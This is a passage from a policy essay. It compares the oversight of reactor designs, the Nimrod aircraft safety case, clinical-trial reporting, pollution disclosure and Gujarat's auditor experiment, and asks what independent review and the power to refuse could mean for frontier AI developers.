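### Reactor designers who must answer the public

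No frontier AI developer has a duty comparable to the one Britain places on companies proposing new types of nuclear reactor. Such a company normally submits its design for a Generic Design Assessment, in which regulators examine it before construction starts. According to the government guidance *New nuclear power stations* (2023), the company must publish information about the design on a website, invite questions and comments, and respond to them. The regulators see the comments and the replies.

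The assessment of the UK HPR1000, a Chinese-designed reactor that CGN and the French company EDF proposed, drew few public comments. The companies published draft safety, environmental and security reports and responded to relevant comments within 30 days, according to UK HPR1000's *Make a comment*. Bradwell B's *Comments process on UK HPR1000 nuclear technology ends* counts just over 70 responses in nearly four years and says that earlier designs drew similar numbers. Some of the comments concerned national nuclear policy or the choice of site, which UK HPR1000's *Common comment themes* lists as outside the scope of the assessment.

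The Environment Agency, one of the regulators, said that relevant comments on an earlier design, the UK EPR, would help it decide whether the design was acceptable. But no public comment is known to have changed any reactor design. The regulators' own experts had more influence. In 2009, they objected that the EPR's control and safety systems were not independent enough of each other, and the designers later agreed to add a backup system that did not rely on computers.

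These experts could also see evidence that the public could not. Under the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Generic Design Assessment (GDA) Comments Process* (2018), a company can mark information as commercially confidential if publishing it would be likely to harm its business, but must still give it to the regulators. A thorough check took years. According to the Office for Nuclear Regulation, four designs entered the first round in 2007 and their designers withdrew two. Assessment of the EPR finished in 2012, and that of the American AP1000 in 2017 after a pause of several years.

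### The Nimrod safety case

The safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod surveillance aircraft had an author, a customer who could reject it and an independent adviser. BAE Systems, the contractor, wrote the first two phases, a team at the Ministry of Defence completed the third, and the defence company QinetiQ advised. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the inquiry report quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books.

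On September 2, 2006, less than 18 months after the safety case was complete, a Nimrod caught fire in the air over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), from the inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" that had missed the key dangers. BAE had left about 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) attributes the fire to leaking fuel that ignited on an exposed hot pipe. The design flaws behind it had existed for years, and the inquiry concluded that a careful safety case would have identified them and prevented the loss (Parallel Project Training, *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*).

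BAE Systems responded that nobody would ever finally determine the cause of the Nimrod crash, and QinetiQ said it would learn from the report, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*.

The Ministry of Defence accepted BAE's safety case with little review or challenge, according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*. The ministry did not profit from the safety case, but it needed to keep the aircraft flying. The adviser also failed to ask the right questions, and the public could not question the safety case because it was not public before the crash. Few outsiders would have understood the fuel system, but any reader would have noticed how many hazards were still open. In 2010, Britain set up a separate regulator for military aviation.

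### Do companies obey publication rules better than public bodies?

Companies sometimes do better than public bodies when the duty is simply to publish. Since 2007, US law has required the sponsors of many clinical trials to post their results on a public register within a year of finishing. Clearer rules took effect in 2017, with fines of more than $10,000 a day.

In *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre examined all 4,209 trials that were due to report by September 2019. Sponsors had posted results for 63.8% of them, and on time for 40.9%. According to the University of Oxford (2020), companies met the deadline for 50% of their trials, compared with 34% for universities, hospitals and similar sponsors and 31% for the US government.

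After adjusting for differences such as the type of trial and the sponsor's experience, the researchers found that companies' odds of reporting on time were 3.08 times those of universities and hospitals. If a university had a 34% chance of meeting the deadline, a company running a similar trial would have about a 61% chance, making it about 1.8 times as likely to report on time, not three times.

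Two smaller studies found the same pattern. *Methodology of clinical trials on sodium-glucose cotransporter 2 inhibitors registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that sponsors had posted results for 46.1% of industry-funded trials of this type of diabetes drug and 11.2% of trials without industry funding. *Trends in clinical research in Saudi Arabia* reports that the figures for completed trials there were 48% for industry and 4% for others. Both counts include trials whose sponsors had no legal duty to report results. In the diabetes drug study, sponsors posted results for 110 of the 124 trials that the US law covered and about a quarter of the other completed trials.

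Staffing is part of the explanation. DeVito and colleagues found that the sponsors with the most trials met the deadline 66% of the time and those with the fewest 21%. Companies still did better after the researchers allowed for this, perhaps because the Food and Drug Administration, which enforces the rule, also decides whether to approve their drugs. The threat of fines can't explain the difference, because the researchers found no record of any fine, though they estimated that the agency could have collected more than $4 billion.

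Despite their advantage, companies were more likely than other sponsors to leave a trial unreported once it was overdue. Companies may deliberately withhold a few results, or they may quickly file everything they intend to file while universities are merely slow. Like the disclosure scores for AI companies, the study measured only whether results appeared, not whether they were accurate or complete.

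### Publishing pollution figures

The US Toxics Release Inventory is a test of what publication can do when nobody has to approve the activity. Since the late 1980s, it has required large factories to report publicly how much of certain chemicals they release each year, but it doesn't limit the amounts. Reported releases of more than 300 chemicals later fell by over 45%, according to *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*.

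The decline suggests that publicity worked, and earlier studies had found that heavy polluters' share prices fell when the figures came out. But only factories in the program have to report, so there is no comparison group to show what would have happened without it. Linda Bui, an economist, studied individual petroleum refineries, accounting for differences in state laws and for rules on other pollutants, and concluded that publicity may have contributed to the decline but was not the only cause. During the 1990s, 14 states also required factories to plan how they would reduce toxic chemicals, and this had a separate effect.

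Some of the decline may not have been real, because companies estimated their releases in different ways and nobody could be sure the figures were accurate. The Transparency Policy Project also points out that companies reported pounds of chemicals, so local residents learned little about how toxic the releases were or who was exposed. The 2004 figures did not come out until April 2006.

### Who pays the auditor?

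In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that are likely to pollute heavily must hire an auditor every year to measure their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the state's pollution regulator over two years. They randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. One group went on choosing and paying its own auditors. For the other, the researchers made four changes:

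- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They sent independent engineers, unannounced, to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more if their readings matched the engineers'.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported that a reading was within the legal limit in 29% of audits. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a proper one typically cost around 40,000, so some auditors had probably not taken all the measurements. The new system reduced false reports by 23 percentage points, or 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that the improvement did not come from choosing more honest auditors.

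The factories then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest ones, which had the most to fear because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for large violations. In extreme cases, it could have a factory's electricity cut off.

The auditors sent their reports to the regulator and the factory, not to the public, so the experiment shows that independent checking can change companies' behaviour without publication if someone can punish them. The researchers made all the changes together and could not separate the effect of each one, so an AI law that copied only the central fund might achieve much less.

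Under Illinois's AI audits, the developer chooses and pays the auditor, as factories did under Gujarat's old system. Even METR, which charges nothing, needs the company's invitation. Audits of AI developers would also be harder to check than audits of factories, because nobody can measure the chance that a model will cause a catastrophe, whereas an engineer can return to a factory ten days later and measure emissions from the same chimney. The nearest equivalent would be for a second team to rerun a random sample of the developer's tests.

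### Is commercial stake the difference?

The table compares the proposals with a frontier AI model.

| Case | Commercial stake | What was published | Who could refuse | Duty to answer | Could rival experts check? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brookhaven's collider | Little; careers and prestige | Full safety report | The US government, which funded it | None known | Yes, from public physics and data | Authors corrected the report; the experiments went ahead |
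| CERN's collider | Little; careers and prestige | Safety reviews | The member states, which funded it | None known | Yes, from public physics and data | Some objections answered; the experiments went ahead |
| Boston laboratory | Little; a university and its public funder | Draft and final risk assessments | NIH, state and city authorities; courts could delay it | NIH had to consider comments | Yes, through a National Research Council committee | Assessment redone; same conclusion |
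| UK reactor designs | Large | Safety reports without trade secrets | Independent regulators | Yes, on the company | Partly; the regulators' experts saw more | Regulators obtained changes; none traced to the public |
| Nimrod | BAE's contract; none for the ministry | Nothing before the crash | The ministry that flew the aircraft | None to the public | No | Fire risk missed; 14 deaths |
| Frontier AI model | Very large | System cards, summaries, some risk reports | Before release, usually only the developer | None to the public | Partly; invited reviewers see more | Some corrections and delays; most releases go ahead |

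Commercial stake does not explain the differences. The reactor companies stood to profit, yet they published their safety reports and answered strangers' questions because they needed the regulators' approval. The Ministry of Defence had no profit at stake but accepted a bad safety case, and NIH, a public agency, wrote a risk assessment so weak that it had to start again. A public body that has already paid for a project may want it to go ahead as badly as a company does.

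The power to refuse permission fits the results better, but only when the body holding it is independent of the project. The US government could have stopped RHIC and the Ministry of Defence could have rejected the Nimrod safety case, but each was judging something it had paid for. Britain's nuclear regulators, by contrast, had not designed the reactors, and the Massachusetts courts had no stake in the laboratory.

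A duty to reply had less effect by itself. The reactor companies answered the public, but no design is known to have changed as a result. California's regulator answered San Francisco's objections to Cruise in writing, then approved the company's request. Such a duty still has some value, since CERN could ignore Rössler only because nobody required it to respond, and a written reply gives the next critic something to respond to.

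Checkable evidence helps explain why Kent could find a mistake in the Brookhaven case from his desk, while nobody outside the Nimrod project could find one there. But Kent's finding led only to a better paper. In Boston, skilled critics could examine the evidence, other bodies could keep the laboratory closed, and NIH redid the work. The reactor regulators had the evidence and the power to refuse, and they got the EPR's safety systems changed. Checkable evidence, skilled critics and the power to refuse seem to matter more in combination than any one of them does alone.

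The Gujarat experiment supports this view more strongly than the other cases do, because every factory in it was a business and the researchers assigned the new auditing system at random. Companies polluted less when they could no longer choose a lenient auditor, even though their commercial stake was the same. But that stake was also why they had wanted a lenient auditor. Companies with more money at stake can spend more on lobbying against an independent regulator or on shaping the rules it enforces.

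A regulator with the power to refuse an AI model would face problems that did not arise in these examples. Physicists could check the collider arguments against public astronomical data, but the most important evidence about Anthropic's unreleased models was inside the company. The EPR's assessment took about five years, and even a six-month review could use up much of an AI model's commercial life.

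### How chosen cases can mislead

The Nimrod safety case is famous because the aircraft crashed. Safety cases for aircraft that retire without an accident don't get public inquiries, so someone who studied only crashes would overestimate how common careless safety cases are. For illustration, if half of all safety cases were careless and carelessness doubled the chance of a crash, two-thirds of the aircraft that crashed would have careless safety cases.

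The collider and Boston cases, by contrast, became well known because critics raised an alarm before anything had gone wrong. As with Anthropic's risk ratings, the lack of a disaster since then is weak evidence that the reports were right.

The reactor record has the opposite problem. It leaves out designs that companies never submitted because they expected rejection. If a regulator's main effect is to discourage bad proposals, counting the changes it demanded will understate its influence.

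Six cases are also too few to separate the possible causes. The reviews of the reactors and the Boston laboratory were long as well as independent, so the extra time could explain part of the difference. Aircraft and reactors also have decades of engineering standards, which frontier AI lacks.

The studies of clinical trials and Gujarat's factories avoid some of these problems, because the researchers included every trial that was due and every eligible factory in two regions. However, the duties in these studies are easy to check. Anyone can see that a trial's results are missing, and an engineer can measure a chimney's smoke, but a wrong estimate of the risk of a rare catastrophe can go unnoticed for as long as the catastrophe doesn't happen.
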